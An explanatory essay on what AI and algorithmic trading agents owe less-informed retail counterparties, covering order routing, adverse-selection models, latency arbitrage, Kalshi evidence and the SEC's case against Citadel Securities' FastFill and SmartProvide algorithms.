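# What AI trading agents owe to less informed human counterparties

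## Who is on the other side of a retail trade

A retail trader is a nonprofessional individual who trades with personal money. When a retail trader buys US stock, the seller is now usually a firm whose software set the price and accepted the order without human review. Such software, which decides by itself what to quote, buy or sell, is called a trading agent. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for, and its counterparty is the party on the other side of the trade.

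Securities law and ethics both bear on what a trading agent owes to a human counterparty who knows less or reacts more slowly. This is now also a problem for people who train AI systems, because language models place orders too. US retail investors traded about $5.4 trillion of shares and exchange-traded funds in 2025, nearly 47% more than in 2024, according to a Vanda Research estimate cited in CFA Institute's *Beyond Price Improvement* (2026).

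### One order for 100 shares

Suppose someone opens a broker's app to buy 100 shares of a company that trades at about $20. Each stock exchange keeps an order book for that company, a list of the offers to buy and to sell that nobody has yet accepted. One exchange's book might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $20.07 | 500 |
| Sell | $20.05 | 200 |
| Sell | $20.04 (the ask) | 300 |
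| Buy | $20.00 (the bid) | 400 |
| Buy | $19.99 | 100 |
| Buy | $19.97 | 600 |

The ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, and the bid is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy. The spread is the difference between them, here 4 cents. The midpoint, $20.02, is a rough estimate of what the share is worth at that moment. Many of the offers in an order book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.04 earns 4 cents a share, if the price does not move between the two trades.

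The buyer can place two main types of order. A market order is an instruction to buy immediately at the best available price. On this exchange, a market order for 100 shares would take 100 of the 300 offered at $20.04, while one for 400 shares would take all 300 and buy the last 100 at $20.05. A limit order sets the highest price the buyer will accept. With a limit of $20.10, the order for 100 shares would also trade immediately at $20.04. Traders call both this order and a market order "marketable". With a limit of $20.01, no seller would match it, so the exchange would add it to the book as the new best bid, where it might wait for a second or all day. The buyer would then be the maker, who posts an order and waits, and whoever eventually sells at $20.01 would be the taker, who accepts an order already posted.

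If the buyer chooses the market order, it goes to the broker, which decides where to send it, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in its investor guide *Executing an Order*. Many investors wrongly assume that the app connects them straight to an exchange. The broker has a duty of best execution, which means seeking the most favorable terms reasonably available, but it can choose among many destinations. *Where Do Stocks Trade?* (2021), a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, sorts them by how they work. Exchanges publish quotes before trades happen. Dark pools also match buyers with sellers but display no quotes. On a single-dealer platform, the firm that runs it takes the other side of every trade. A wholesaler is a market maker that fills other brokers' orders, either by trading against them itself or by sending them on.

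Most retail orders go first to a wholesaler, which often pays the broker for them (payment for order flow). In an order against Citadel Securities, which then handled about 35% of US retail share volume, the SEC (2017) said that many wholesalers process marketable orders without human involvement. For a buy order, their algorithms decide whether to sell the customer shares from the firm's own account (internalization) or look for the shares elsewhere and pass them on. According to CFA Institute, the algorithms also estimate whether an order could push the market against the firm, and that estimate affects both the customer's price and where the order is routed.

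The benchmark for the price is the displayed quote. A public data feed collects the best bid and ask from every exchange and identifies the highest bid and lowest ask nationwide, which form the national quote. This example assumes that the book above holds both. During the period the SEC examined, Citadel Securities filled the retail orders it internalized at the national quote or better, and often slightly better. If the wholesaler in the example sells at $20.03, the buyer receives price improvement of 1 cent a share, or $1 on the order. The improvement can be far smaller. In an SEC example, a buyer pays $9.999 when the ask is $10.00, which is an improvement of a tenth of a cent. Nobody guarantees the buyer any improvement, and the quote may move before the order arrives.

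A moment later the phone shows 100 shares bought at $20.03. The buyer has paid a dollar less than at the ask of $20.04, but a dollar more than at the midpoint of $20.02. That extra dollar is the cost of trading at once, and the wholesaler keeps it if it can replace the shares at the midpoint. Both figures are correct, so a broker can advertise the saving while a critic complains about the cost. The economists Robert Battalio and Robert Jennings, whose study of retail orders CFA Institute cites, found that wholesalers used outside sources to fill 28.6% of the shares in their sample. The wholesaler itself was presumably the counterparty for the rest.

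### The software that trades

The simplest trading agents follow fixed rules that people wrote. Citadel Securities once ran one called SmartProvide, which switched on when the public feed showed a better price than a direct feed from an exchange. For a customer who wanted to buy, it posted a bid below the public ask for one to five seconds. About 18% of the shares it handled traded at that lower price, and those customers gained. When nobody sold at that price, the firm's other algorithms resumed handling the order, and the SEC found that some customers ended up with a worse price than they would have had without SmartProvide. The SEC also found that the firm had given brokers a misleading description of how it handled their orders. The firm has since dropped SmartProvide. Still, anyone with access to a rule like this can read it and work out whom it will help or hurt.

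That is harder with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward such as profit, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. Nobody writes down the resulting trading rule. The method suits tasks with a clear score, such as setting a market maker's quotes or splitting a large order into small pieces that will not move the price. Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden, which uses the method to split orders, for institutional clients in 2020. It is hard to say how much trading such agents do in late 2026, because public trade reports give the price, size and time of a trade but not how either side's software was built.

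Language-model agents are the newest, and much more visible. They take instructions in ordinary English, and brokers let them place orders through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The US broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. At launch, each agent could trade only shares, with options and cryptocurrency to follow, and could spend only what the customer had deposited in a separate account (Robinhood 2026). By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts 2026), and the company had begun offering ready-made agents, which run on OpenAI or Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can ask for $200 of Ford stock or describe a whole strategy. Roberts also reports nearly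 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be about 200 for each of the 150,000 accounts, so the count probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

Other brokers differ mainly in how much they let the agent do alone. Robinhood customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off, according to the company's product page, *Put institutional power to work*. In October 2026 Interactive Brokers (2026) announced that eligible clients could authorize a connected AI to monitor more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and to submit trades that meet the client's criteria. *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that clients need not approve each trade. The German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, as *Scalable Capital öffnet seine Brokerage-Plattform für KI-Assistenten via MCP*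 (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reported in August. Charles Schwab is more cautious. It blocks agents that try to log in to client accounts, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the company's pilot of a controlled connection for a single model, which is barred from moving clients' money.

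Professional desks seem slower to hand trading over to AI. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that the asset manager Acadian uses AI to execute trades under human oversight. The traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents may go rogue and relationships between people still matter in their business. An amateur with a phone can therefore hand orders to a language model more freely than many professionals are willing to.

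A personal agent does not change the route an order takes, however. The order still goes to the broker and then, in most cases, to a wholesaler that sees more of the market and reacts faster than a language model can. Although both sides now use software, a person still bears any loss on the retail side.

### Whom the agent acts for

Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, lists questions a broker could ask about an agent before letting it connect, as part of a proposed "know your agent" check. The first is "Who is the agent acting for?" A trading agent can be in one of three positions in relation to any particular human.

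An AI agent may act for the retail trader. A Robinhood customer's own agent does this, and so does a broker's routing software when it looks for the best place to send the customer's order. The agent should then improve the customer's result, and the difficulties are how well it does so and who answers for its mistakes. An agent connected to Robinhood can read the positions, balances and order history in all of the customer's accounts but can trade in only one, as lawyers at Husch Blackwell explain on LexBlog. Robinhood states that it does not supervise or audit these agents and that the customer bears the risk of their orders, though the law on this is unsettled. The broker's interest can also conflict with the customer's. Carolan points out that a firm that charges for each transaction gains from an agent that trades around the clock, whereas a customer who has to work and sleep would trade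 less.

An agent may instead quote a price to a customer who relies on it. The wholesaler's agent in the 100-share order does this, as does the software behind a single-dealer platform. The agent acts for the firm, which is trading on its own account, so anything the customer saves reduces the firm's earnings. But the customer did not choose the wholesaler, cannot see what other firms would have charged, and learns the price only after the trade. The agent has considerable freedom in setting that price. The SEC found that Citadel Securities generally decided how much price improvement to give separately for each client broker and each order. Two people who bought the same stock at the same moment through different brokers could therefore have paid different prices, with no way of knowing it.

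The agent may also trade with a stranger in an anonymous market. If the buyer had posted the limit order at $20.01 on an exchange, any agent could have filled it, including one that had just processed bad news about the company. The seller would not know whether the bid came from a retiree or a hedge fund, and neither side would have promised anything beyond the trade.

An agent's position depends on its relationship to the other party, not on its software, and one purchase can involve all of the positions. A customer's language-model agent sends the order, and the wholesaler's agent quotes that customer a price. If the wholesaler's agent first buys the shares on an exchange, it trades there with a stranger, perhaps a market maker's agent that will never receive information about where the order came from.

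An agent that acts for a person clearly owes its duty to that person. When it quotes to a customer or trades with a stranger, it already has a principal other than the human across the trade. If the wholesaler's agent sells the 100 shares at $20.039 instead of $20.03, its firm makes another 90 cents at the buyer's expense. Few buyers would notice, but around the beginning of 2017 Citadel Securities was receiving orders for about 1.7 billion shares a day, and a tenth of a cent per share would come to $1.7 million daily. The firm can reasonably expect its agent to bring in a good result. Does the agent also owe the buyer an honest quote, a fair price or a warning, or does it owe nothing beyond obeying the law?

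## How unequal information sets the price

What a wholesaler's agent owes someone buying 100 shares depends partly on where the wholesaler's earnings come from. Part of the spread covers staff, computers and the risk of holding shares, and the rest exists because some traders know more than others.

A market maker posts prices to strangers, some of whom know more than it does about what a share is worth. They will buy if the share is worth more than the ask but not if it is worth less, so the market maker is most likely to sell when its price is too low. This problem is called adverse selection. The analyst Jack Treynor, writing as Walter Bagehot, concluded in 1971 that to survive, a market maker must gain more from people who trade because they need cash or want to invest than it loses to people who trade on information. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes the passage.

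### The Glosten-Milgrom model

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, model a market maker that posts a bid and an ask for one share. Traders arrive one at a time, see both prices, and buy, sell or leave. Some have private information about the share's value. The others trade for personal reasons, such as a promotion or a lost job, and the market maker cannot tell the two groups apart. The market maker has no costs, and competition holds its expected profit on every trade at zero, so only unequal information can cause a spread between the bid and the ask.

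Say the share is worth either $101 or $99, with equal odds, and 20 of every 100 traders know which. The other 80 are equally likely to buy or sell. If the value is $101, the 20 informed traders all buy, as do 40 of the uninformed, which makes 60 buyers. If the value is $99, only the 40 uninformed buy. A buy order therefore means a 60% chance that the share is worth $101, and its expected value, given that someone wants to buy it, is

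0.6 × $101 + 0.4 × $99 = $100.20

The ask is $100.20, because a market maker who charged more would lose the customer to a competitor, and one who charged less would lose money on average. The same reasoning for a sell order gives a bid of $99.80. In this example, each quote differs from $100 by the informed share of traders, 20%, times the $1 difference between the true value and $100.

Each informed trader gains 80 cents, by paying $100.20 for a share worth $101 or by receiving $99.80 for one worth $99. Each uninformed trader loses 20 cents on average. In total, the 20 informed traders gain $16 and the 80 uninformed traders lose $16. The market maker keeps nothing, so all the money the informed traders make comes from the uninformed, although the two groups never deal with each other directly.

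Every trade also changes the next quote. After one purchase, the market maker puts the probability that the value is $101 at 60%, and the same calculation gives a new bid of $100.00 and a new ask of about $100.38. If the value is $101, purchases will outnumber sales and the quotes will climb toward it. Das's *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model* applies this reasoning in a trading agent that estimates a changing value from the orders it receives and sets its bid and ask accordingly.

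The uninformed traders in the example trade at any price, but real people can refuse to trade. Suppose none of them will accept a cost above 15 cents. At an ask of $100.15 and a bid of $99.85, the market maker loses $17 to informed traders for every $12 it collects from the others. If it widens the spread, only informed traders remain, so no quote is workable and trading stops. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a shutdown can prolong itself, because private information can't affect the price without trades. They suggest giving the market maker some monopoly power but limiting its spread, so that it loses on some trades and recovers the money on others. Everyone could then be better off, which is an economic argument for requiring market makers to keep quoting.

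### Kyle's lambda

Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, also from 1985, deals with the size of orders. One insider knows the value and chooses how many shares to trade, while uninformed traders buy and sell random amounts. The market maker sees only the net total and sets the price from it:

price = prior expected value + λ × (shares bought − shares sold)

Lambda (λ) is the price move per unit traded. In the single-round version, λ = σ_v / 2σ_u, where σ_v is the standard deviation of the share's value and σ_u is the standard deviation of the uninformed traders' net orders. If σ_v is $1 and σ_u is 10,000 shares, a net purchase of 1,000 shares raises the price by 5 cents. With half as much uninformed trading, the same purchase raises it by 10 cents. The insider limits its order somewhat because a larger one would push the price further against it.

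### Why uninformed orders are worth buying

A firm that dealt only with uninformed traders would not need to protect itself against informed ones. In the example, it could buy and sell at $100.00 and break even, apart from its running costs. If it earned more than those costs, it could use the surplus to pay for the orders, share it with customers or keep it.

The firm does not need to judge how informed each customer is, because the source of an order is a good enough guide. A 1991 report by a committee of the brokerage industry's self-regulator confirmed that buyers of order flow routinely excluded professional traders' orders (cited in Battalio and Holden, 2001).

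If a wholesaler now takes 40 of the 80 uninformed orders, the exchange keeps the other 40 and all 20 informed ones, so a third of its orders come from informed traders. The exchange's ask rises to $100.33 and its bid falls to $99.67. The wholesaler sells to its retail customers at $100.30.

| Price for a buyer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $100.00 | Cost of serving only uninformed traders |
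| $100.20 | Ask in the undivided market |
| $100.30 | Retail fill at the wholesaler |
| $100.33 | Displayed ask after the wholesaler has taken half the uninformed orders |

The customer's record correctly shows 3 cents of price improvement. Yet the customer paid 10 cents more than in the undivided market and 30 cents more than it costs to serve uninformed traders alone. The displayed ask is a poor benchmark here because diverting retail orders raised it.

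For every 100 traders, uninformed traders now lose $25.33 instead of $16. The wholesaler receives $12 of this. Informed traders receive the other $13.33, less than before, because the exchange's wider spread costs them money too.

The outcome depends heavily on the wholesaler's price. If competition brought it below $100.20, retail customers would do better than in the undivided market. The uninformed traders left on the exchange, such as a pension fund that sells shares to pay benefits, would still lose 13 cents more per share than before. Uninformed traders as a group would gain only if the wholesaler's price fell below about $100.07.

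Critics call this diversion of the safest orders cream-skimming, and Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara (1996) tested for it in *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?*. They modeled how trades arrived on the New York and Cincinnati stock exchanges for stocks known to be covered by order-purchase agreements. The information content of the orders differed significantly between the two exchanges, consistent with cream-skimming. This is good evidence of sorting, but it can still benefit retail customers if firms pass enough of the gain on to them.

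Wholesalers in US stocks apparently do pass some of the savings on to retail traders. Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner (2023), in *The Retail Execution Quality Landscape*, estimated that moving retail orders to exchanges would raise retail traders' costs, measured from the midpoint, by 30% and cut institutions' costs by 12.3%. In the example, wholesalers would be charging roughly $100.15 rather than $100.30. The estimate assumes that liquidity providers on exchanges would keep the same margins after the move. Adams, Kasten and Kelley (2021, abstract reproduced by The Evidence-Based Investor) also found that retail traders get cheaper fills, mainly because their orders are uninformed, but concluded that the standard measures overstate the savings.

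Orders from retail savings plans are a purer test because they are predictable and carry no information. The model would therefore predict better prices for them, but a 2026 study found that they received slightly worse ones, according to mlquants in *Quant Papers (Market MicroStructure, Algo Trading and HFT)*. The newsletter attributes this to market makers' ability to profit from customers whose broker has already decided where their orders go.

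A wholesaler may also have some influence over its own benchmark, because the largest wholesalers make markets on exchanges too. If such a firm always fills retail orders 3 cents below the displayed ask, every cent added to that ask earns it another cent on each retail purchase. *Anticompetitive Price Referencing* (van Kervel and Yueshen, 2023) models this incentive. In the model, market makers compete less on the exchange and trading becomes more expensive everywhere, but the fills still satisfy best execution because they match the exchange's price. Adding market makers or auctioning each retail order does not solve the problem in the model. These results are theoretical, and Dyhrberg and colleagues found no sign in their data that wholesalers abuse market power.

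### Realized spread, price impact and markouts

A trader who pays 30 cents over the midpoint may be covering the market maker's losses to informed traders or adding to its profit. To find out which, researchers look at where the price goes next. For a purchase, they calculate:

- effective spread = 2 × (trade price − midpoint at the time of the trade)
- price impact = 2 × (later midpoint − midpoint at the time of the trade)
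- realized spread = 2 × (trade price − later midpoint)

For a sale, the signs are reversed. The factor of 2 makes the results comparable with the full bid-ask spread. The effective spread is the sum of the price impact, which the market maker loses because the price moves against it, and the realized spread, which it keeps.

The buyer in the earlier example paid $20.03 when the midpoint was $20.02, an effective spread of 2 cents. If the midpoint five minutes later is $20.024, price impact is 0.8 cents and realized spread is 1.2 cents. If the midpoint is instead $20.05, price impact is 6 cents and realized spread is −4 cents, so the wholesaler sold too cheaply.

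Trading desks usually speak of markouts, meaning how far the market price has moved in one side's favor a set time after a trade. Measured from the trade price of $20.03 to a later midpoint of $20.024, the wholesaler's markout is +0.6 cents a share and the buyer's is −0.6 cents. The wholesaler's markout is always half the realized spread.

In the undivided Glosten-Milgrom market, the 20 cents that a buyer pays over $100 is, on average, all price impact, so the market maker keeps none of it. A retail fill at $100.30 has no price impact because the order carried no information, so the wholesaler keeps all 30 cents. Real orders fall between these extremes. Dyhrberg and colleagues measured an average price impact of 0.37% of the share price for orders sent to wholesalers and 0.53% for orders sent to exchanges. Retail orders are therefore safer to fill, but they still have considerable price impact.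 The realized spread is not pure profit either, since the firm must also pay its fixed costs and bear the risk of holding shares.

The result can depend on how long after the trade it is measured. Rule 605, under which US trading venues publish monthly reports on execution quality, used only a five-minute horizon. Global Trading's *Six market makers delivered $461m price improvement for US retail in April* calls this too coarse for fast trading and describes a change to the rule that adds measurements at 50 milliseconds, one second, 15 seconds and one minute. Dyhrberg and colleagues think the five-minute figure is still a fair guide to what market makers lose, because prices react to a trade almost at once and then level off.

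### When the party quoting knows more

The market maker in these models knows less than some of its customers, but a wholesaler's agent that quotes to retail traders usually knows more than they do. Glosten and Milgrom briefly consider such a case and find that if several market makers compete, and all of them know at least as much as any trader, the bid and the ask are the same. For example, when every market maker knows that a share is worth $101, an uninformed customer can buy or sell it at $101 and loses nothing by knowing less.

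Customers are much worse off if only one firm knows the share's value and can choose which orders to fill. In the divided market, 40 uninformed orders go to a wholesaler. Suppose its agent knows the value. If the value is $99, the agent sells to every retail buyer at a cent below the displayed ask. If the value is $101, it passes the buyers on to the exchange. It does the opposite with sellers.

The exchange then receives 60 buyers when the value is $101: 20 informed traders, its own 20 uninformed traders, and 20 uninformed traders whom the wholesaler passed on. When the value is $99, it receives only its own 20 uninformed buyers. A buy order on the exchange now implies a 75% chance that the value is $101, so the ask rises to $100.50. The retail buyers whom the agent chooses to serve pay $100.49, a price improvement of one cent, for a share worth $99. Per 100 traders, the uninformed lose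 about $40 in total, compared with $16 in the undivided market, and the wholesaler makes about $30.

Markouts would expose this agent, although price improvement statistics would not. The retail orders it fills lose $1.49 a share once the value is known, and those it passes on gain 50 cents. An honest agent's two groups of orders should have much more similar results, although its need to balance its holdings could cause some difference.

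No wholesaler knows this much about a share's value. Dyhrberg and colleagues also note that agreements with brokers do not let wholesalers pick which retail orders to execute, or when. A wholesaler must see that every order is filled, but it can still choose which ones to internalize, and the agent in the example exploits this choice.

Sports betting is a real case in which the better informed party sets the price. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) recounts the economist Steven Levitt's 2004 study of betting on American football. The bookmakers' forecasts were at least as good as any bettor's, and Levitt found no evidence of bettors who systematically beat them. The bookmakers profited by setting prices to exploit the bettors' biases, which is profitable only for a bookmaker with market power.

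### Informed trading on Kalshi

On Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange for bets on events, researchers can observe what a contract was really worth at the time of a trade, which they can rarely do for shares. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and the public record shows whether the taker bet on yes or no. In a paper on the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference site, Bartlett and O'Hara used 41.6 million Kalshi trades from July 2021 to March 2026 to compare two types of market. "Single-name" markets concern one company or person, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, so a few people may know the answer in advance. "Broad-based" markets concern things like inflation or the S&P 500, about which hardly anyone has decisive private information.

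They estimated Kyle's lambda for each market by relating price changes over five-minute intervals to the net number of contracts that takers bought. They measured prices in log-odds, a scale that makes moves near 50 cents comparable with moves near zero or a dollar. Around 50 cents, 0.1 on this scale is about 2.5 cents. They then extended the comparison to the rest of the exchange, except bets that combine several events.

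| Type of market | Lambda relative to single-name markets (log-odds per 1,000 contracts) | Average overpricing of yes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-name | baseline | 4.5 |
| Broad-based | −0.106 | 0.2 |
| Politics | −0.073 | 1.1 |
| Sports | −0.096 | 1.3 |
| Entertainment | −0.117 | 3.1 |
| Weather | +0.070 | 1.0 |
| Other | −0.061 | 2.4 |

Lambda in broad-based markets was only about half as high as in single-name markets, as the theory predicts. Weather markets, however, had a high lambda even though nobody has inside information about tomorrow's temperature. To explain this, Bartlett and O'Hara separated orders that proved right from orders that proved wrong. In single-name markets, right orders moved the price about 15 times as much per contract as wrong ones. Weather had the largest response to wrong orders of any category, probably because many traders react to the same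 forecast at once. A high lambda can therefore come from a crowd as well as from insiders, and a market-making agent that relies on lambda alone will sometimes mistake one for the other.

The usual theory is less accurate about who pays. An informed trader on Kalshi can cost the maker the full difference between the contract's price and its final value of $0 or $1. If the price is 50 cents and 20% of takers are informed, the arithmetic from the Glosten-Milgrom example implies that the maker would need to charge 10 cents over the midpoint to break even. The actual figure averaged about 3 cents, enough to cover losses only if no more than 6% of takers were informed. Makers still earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets and 0.82 cents in broad-based ones. These earnings exclude fees and assume that makers held their contracts until the event was decided, which similar data from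 the rival exchange Polymarket suggest they mostly do.

The extra money came from takers who bet on yes too readily. In single-name markets, contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. When the answer turned out to be no, takers who had bet on yes lost $18.2 million to makers, while those who had bet on no won $12.0 million from them. In the Bezos market, members of his stepson's fraternity reportedly traded on a tip that Bezos would stay away, but makers still made $29,274. Makers lost $85,407 during a Netflix earnings call, in a market on whether the company would say "Warner Bros". An executive said "Warner Brothers" instead, and attentive traders realized that this did not count.

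Makers can partly predict this danger. Bartlett and O'Hara measured how one-sided recent orders had been in single-name markets, excluding prices near zero or a dollar. Makers lost $12 per $500 traded in the most one-sided fifth of the sample and earned $36 to $46 in each of the other fifths. An agent that tracked this measure could widen its quotes or withdraw before the losses came.

In the Glosten-Milgrom model, competition removes market makers' profit. On Kalshi, that profit stayed between one and three cents per single-name contract while monthly volume in those markets grew from 0.3 million contracts to more than 80 million. A trader who tried to correct the prices by only selling yes would have made more money in total, but the results would have varied over three times as much from market to market. The worst results would all have come in markets where the answer was yes, including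 those where insiders had known the answer.

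## How a speed advantage is used against slower traders

A market maker can also lose money to a trader who knows nothing secret. When public news changes what a share is worth, quotes posted before the news are stale until their owners cancel them. A trader whose order reaches the exchange before the cancellation can trade at the old price. This is called latency arbitrage, or sniping. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed it on the way exchanges process orders.

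### A race for a stale quote

Suppose a market maker is offering 300 shares at $20.04 when S&P 500 futures jump in Chicago. Each share is now worth about $20.06. Several firms' computers receive news of the jump at the same instant, and their messages reach the exchange a few microseconds (millionths of a second) apart.

| Microseconds after the signal | Message reaching the exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|
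| 50 | Firm A: buy 300 shares at $20.04 | Filled |
| 57 | Market maker: cancel the offer | Too late |
| 61 | Firm B: buy 300 shares at $20.04 | Nothing left at that price |

Firm A gains 2 cents a share, or $6, at the market maker's expense.

A market maker that is as fast as its rivals can still fail to cancel its offer in time, because the exchange handles messages one at a time. If it is one of six equally fast firms reacting, its cancellation has a five-in-six chance of arriving too late. A slow trader who had posted the same offer would lose every time. Market makers widen their spreads to cover these losses, so everyone who trades on the exchange pays part of the cost. Each firm also has a reason to keep buying faster equipment, which Budish and colleagues consider a waste for society because it doesn't increase the total profit available from these races.

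### What the races cost, and whom

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures races between traders to trade or cancel, using 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages from 43 trading days in 2015. The messages include failed attempts, so they show who lost each race as well as who won, while ordinary market data show only the winner. An average FTSE 100 stock had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and the winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these stocks.

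The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of them lost money for the winner if the position is valued one second later. But there were so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimate their total value at roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They calculated that eliminating the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. The races cost an individual about 0.005% of the value traded, or 10 cents on a $2,000 purchase, and the researchers conclude that ordinary households need not worry about this when they save for retirement.

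Professionals bear most of the direct losses. The six most active firms accounted for about 80% of the taking in races but supplied only 42% of the quotes that were taken. The other 58% came from all other participants, including smaller trading firms and any individuals with orders waiting on the exchange.

Fast agents can easily exploit an individual's waiting order. A retail trader might bid $20.01 for 100 shares instead of paying the ask of $20.04, and then go back to work. If bad news cuts the share's value to $19.95, a fast agent sells at $20.01 and the retail trader is down $6 before seeing the headline. If good news raises the value, nobody sells at $20.01 and the order stays unfilled. The 3 cents a share that the trader hoped to save is compensation for taking this risk.

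The speed gap has since become enormous. In *Nanosecond Microstructure*, Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp timed reactions to trades in European stock index futures from January to August 2025. The fastest traders, whose rules are built into hardware, usually responded in 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds. For ordinary participants, the middle half of response times ran from 107 to 218 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), about a million times slower. The method assumes that each order responds to the latest trade, which is a rough guess for slow traders, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

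New counts of races are harder to get. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines futures orders that reach the Chicago exchange CME within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation for this timing, but the study cannot confirm it because the exchange's public feed leaves out failed attempts.

Cryptocurrency pools provide a more recent measure of what stale prices cost. In these pools, people deposit two currencies and a formula sets the exchange rate, which changes only when someone trades. On the Ethereum network, that can leave a price stale for about 12 seconds. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) compared four such pools with Binance, a much faster exchange, from June to August 2026. When the market was trending, traders who bought during a rise or sold during a fall got prices 0.11 percentage points better than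 those who traded against the trend. The depositors pay this difference, which is $11 on a $10,000 trade.

### The public feed and the direct feeds

Many dark pools copy their prices from elsewhere, so a trader who never posts a quote can still get a stale price. In a study summarized by Markets Media, at least 4% of dark trading took place at stale reference prices. High-frequency traders were on the profitable side of such trades 96% to 99% of the time, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026).

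US wholesalers also price retail orders by reference to the national quote on the public feed, which a central processor needs time to compile. Exchanges sell direct feeds that skip the processor and list every displayed order. According to figures in the SEC's order against Citadel Securities, processing alone took 4 to 5 milliseconds on average at the start of 2010 and less than one millisecond by early 2016. The public feed at that time left out quotes for fewer than 100 shares.

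For most stocks, the two views of the market match 99.9% of the time, or all but 23 seconds of the trading day, according to an industry study cited in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Citadel Settlement, Off-Exchange Market Makers, and Giant Brokerages*. However, according to the same study, about 30% of trading happens as quotes change, which is when a mismatch is likely.

### FastFill and SmartProvide

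Citadel Securities had both kinds of feed, and from late 2007 to January 2010 it ran two algorithms that looked for differences between them. FastFill acted when a direct feed showed a better price for the customer than the public feed did. If the public feed showed shares on offer at $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.00, FastFill immediately sold the customer shares from the firm's own account at $10.01, usually minus a small price improvement. It didn't give the customer the $10.00 price or try to get it on the exchange.

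Between June 2008 and January 2010, FastFill filled about 2.7 million retail orders, and the customer did not always lose. It filled the whole order at one price, even when the market was offering far fewer shares than the customer wanted. Suppose an exchange has 300 shares at $10.00, 200 at $10.01 and plenty at $10.02, and FastFill sells at $10.009:

| Order | Cost on the exchange | Cost with FastFill | Result for the customer |
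|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shares | $1,000.00 | $1,000.90 | 90 cents worse |
| 1,000 shares | $10,012.00 | $10,009.00 | $3.00 better |

The SEC found that, among the real orders, FastFill led to a better overall price for a substantial number of mostly larger orders and a worse price for a substantial number of smaller ones. In the example, the customer with 100 shares would still see a recorded price improvement of a tenth of a cent per share, because the improvement was measured against the stale price of $10.01.

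FastFill did not guarantee the firm a profit. It tried to buy replacement shares at the better price for less than 6.9% of the shares it sold, and about 45% of those attempts bought none. For the shares it didn't try to replace, the firm took the other side of the trade, knowing the price was in its favor.

SmartProvide, the algorithm that posted a low bid for the customer and waited at most one to five seconds, handled the opposite case. If the public feed showed an offer at $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.02, the firm posted a bid for the customer at, say, $10.00 instead of selling to the customer at $10.01. Most of the shares didn't trade at the lower price. Of the roughly 690,000 orders SmartProvide handled from June 2008, the firm eventually filled about 490,000 from its own account.

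The firm checked whom the stale price favored, trading at once when it was the firm and waiting when it was the customer.

Citadel Securities agreed to pay $22.6 million without admitting or denying the findings: $5.2 million in gains, about $1.5 million in interest and a $16 million penalty. The gains averaged about $1.50 for each order the two algorithms handled.

The firm's violation was describing market orders misleadingly. It had told some brokers that a market order was an order to trade at the "best offer (bid) price currently available in the marketplace", which suggested that customers would get the best price the firm could see. The provision it violated covers misleading statements made to obtain money, and negligence is enough for a violation. When the SEC (2017) announced the settlement, Stephanie Avakian, then acting head of enforcement, said, "Internalizers can't suggest they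 are doing one thing yet do another." The SEC did not say in its order that buying faster data or trading on it is wrong, and it left open whether the firm had breached the duty of best execution. An accurate description might therefore have been enough to avoid this charge, even if the algorithms had stayed the same.

### Must a dealer honor a price it knows is stale?

In *Fast Trader Pulled a Fast One on Some Customers*, the columnist Matt Levine called it "a bit rough" to expect Citadel Securities to take a loss by selling at a stale public price. He estimated that the firm's ordinary price improvement saved customers more in one day than the two algorithms earned in two years.

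The first point is reasonable. If a dealer had to sell at $10.01 when shares cost $10.02, its own customers would exploit the outdated price, and it would charge everyone more to make up for the loss. But SmartProvide is a poor example. For many stocks it used only one direct feed, so the $10.01 offer might still have been available on an exchange that feed didn't cover. The public feed was only milliseconds behind, so a one-second wait was much longer than needed to find out. The savings are measured against the public quote, the same benchmark that made FastFill's prices look favorable to customers.

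The argument also does not justify what FastFill does. If a dealer does not have to sell at a stale price that is too low, it is hard to see why a customer should have to buy at a stale price that is too high.

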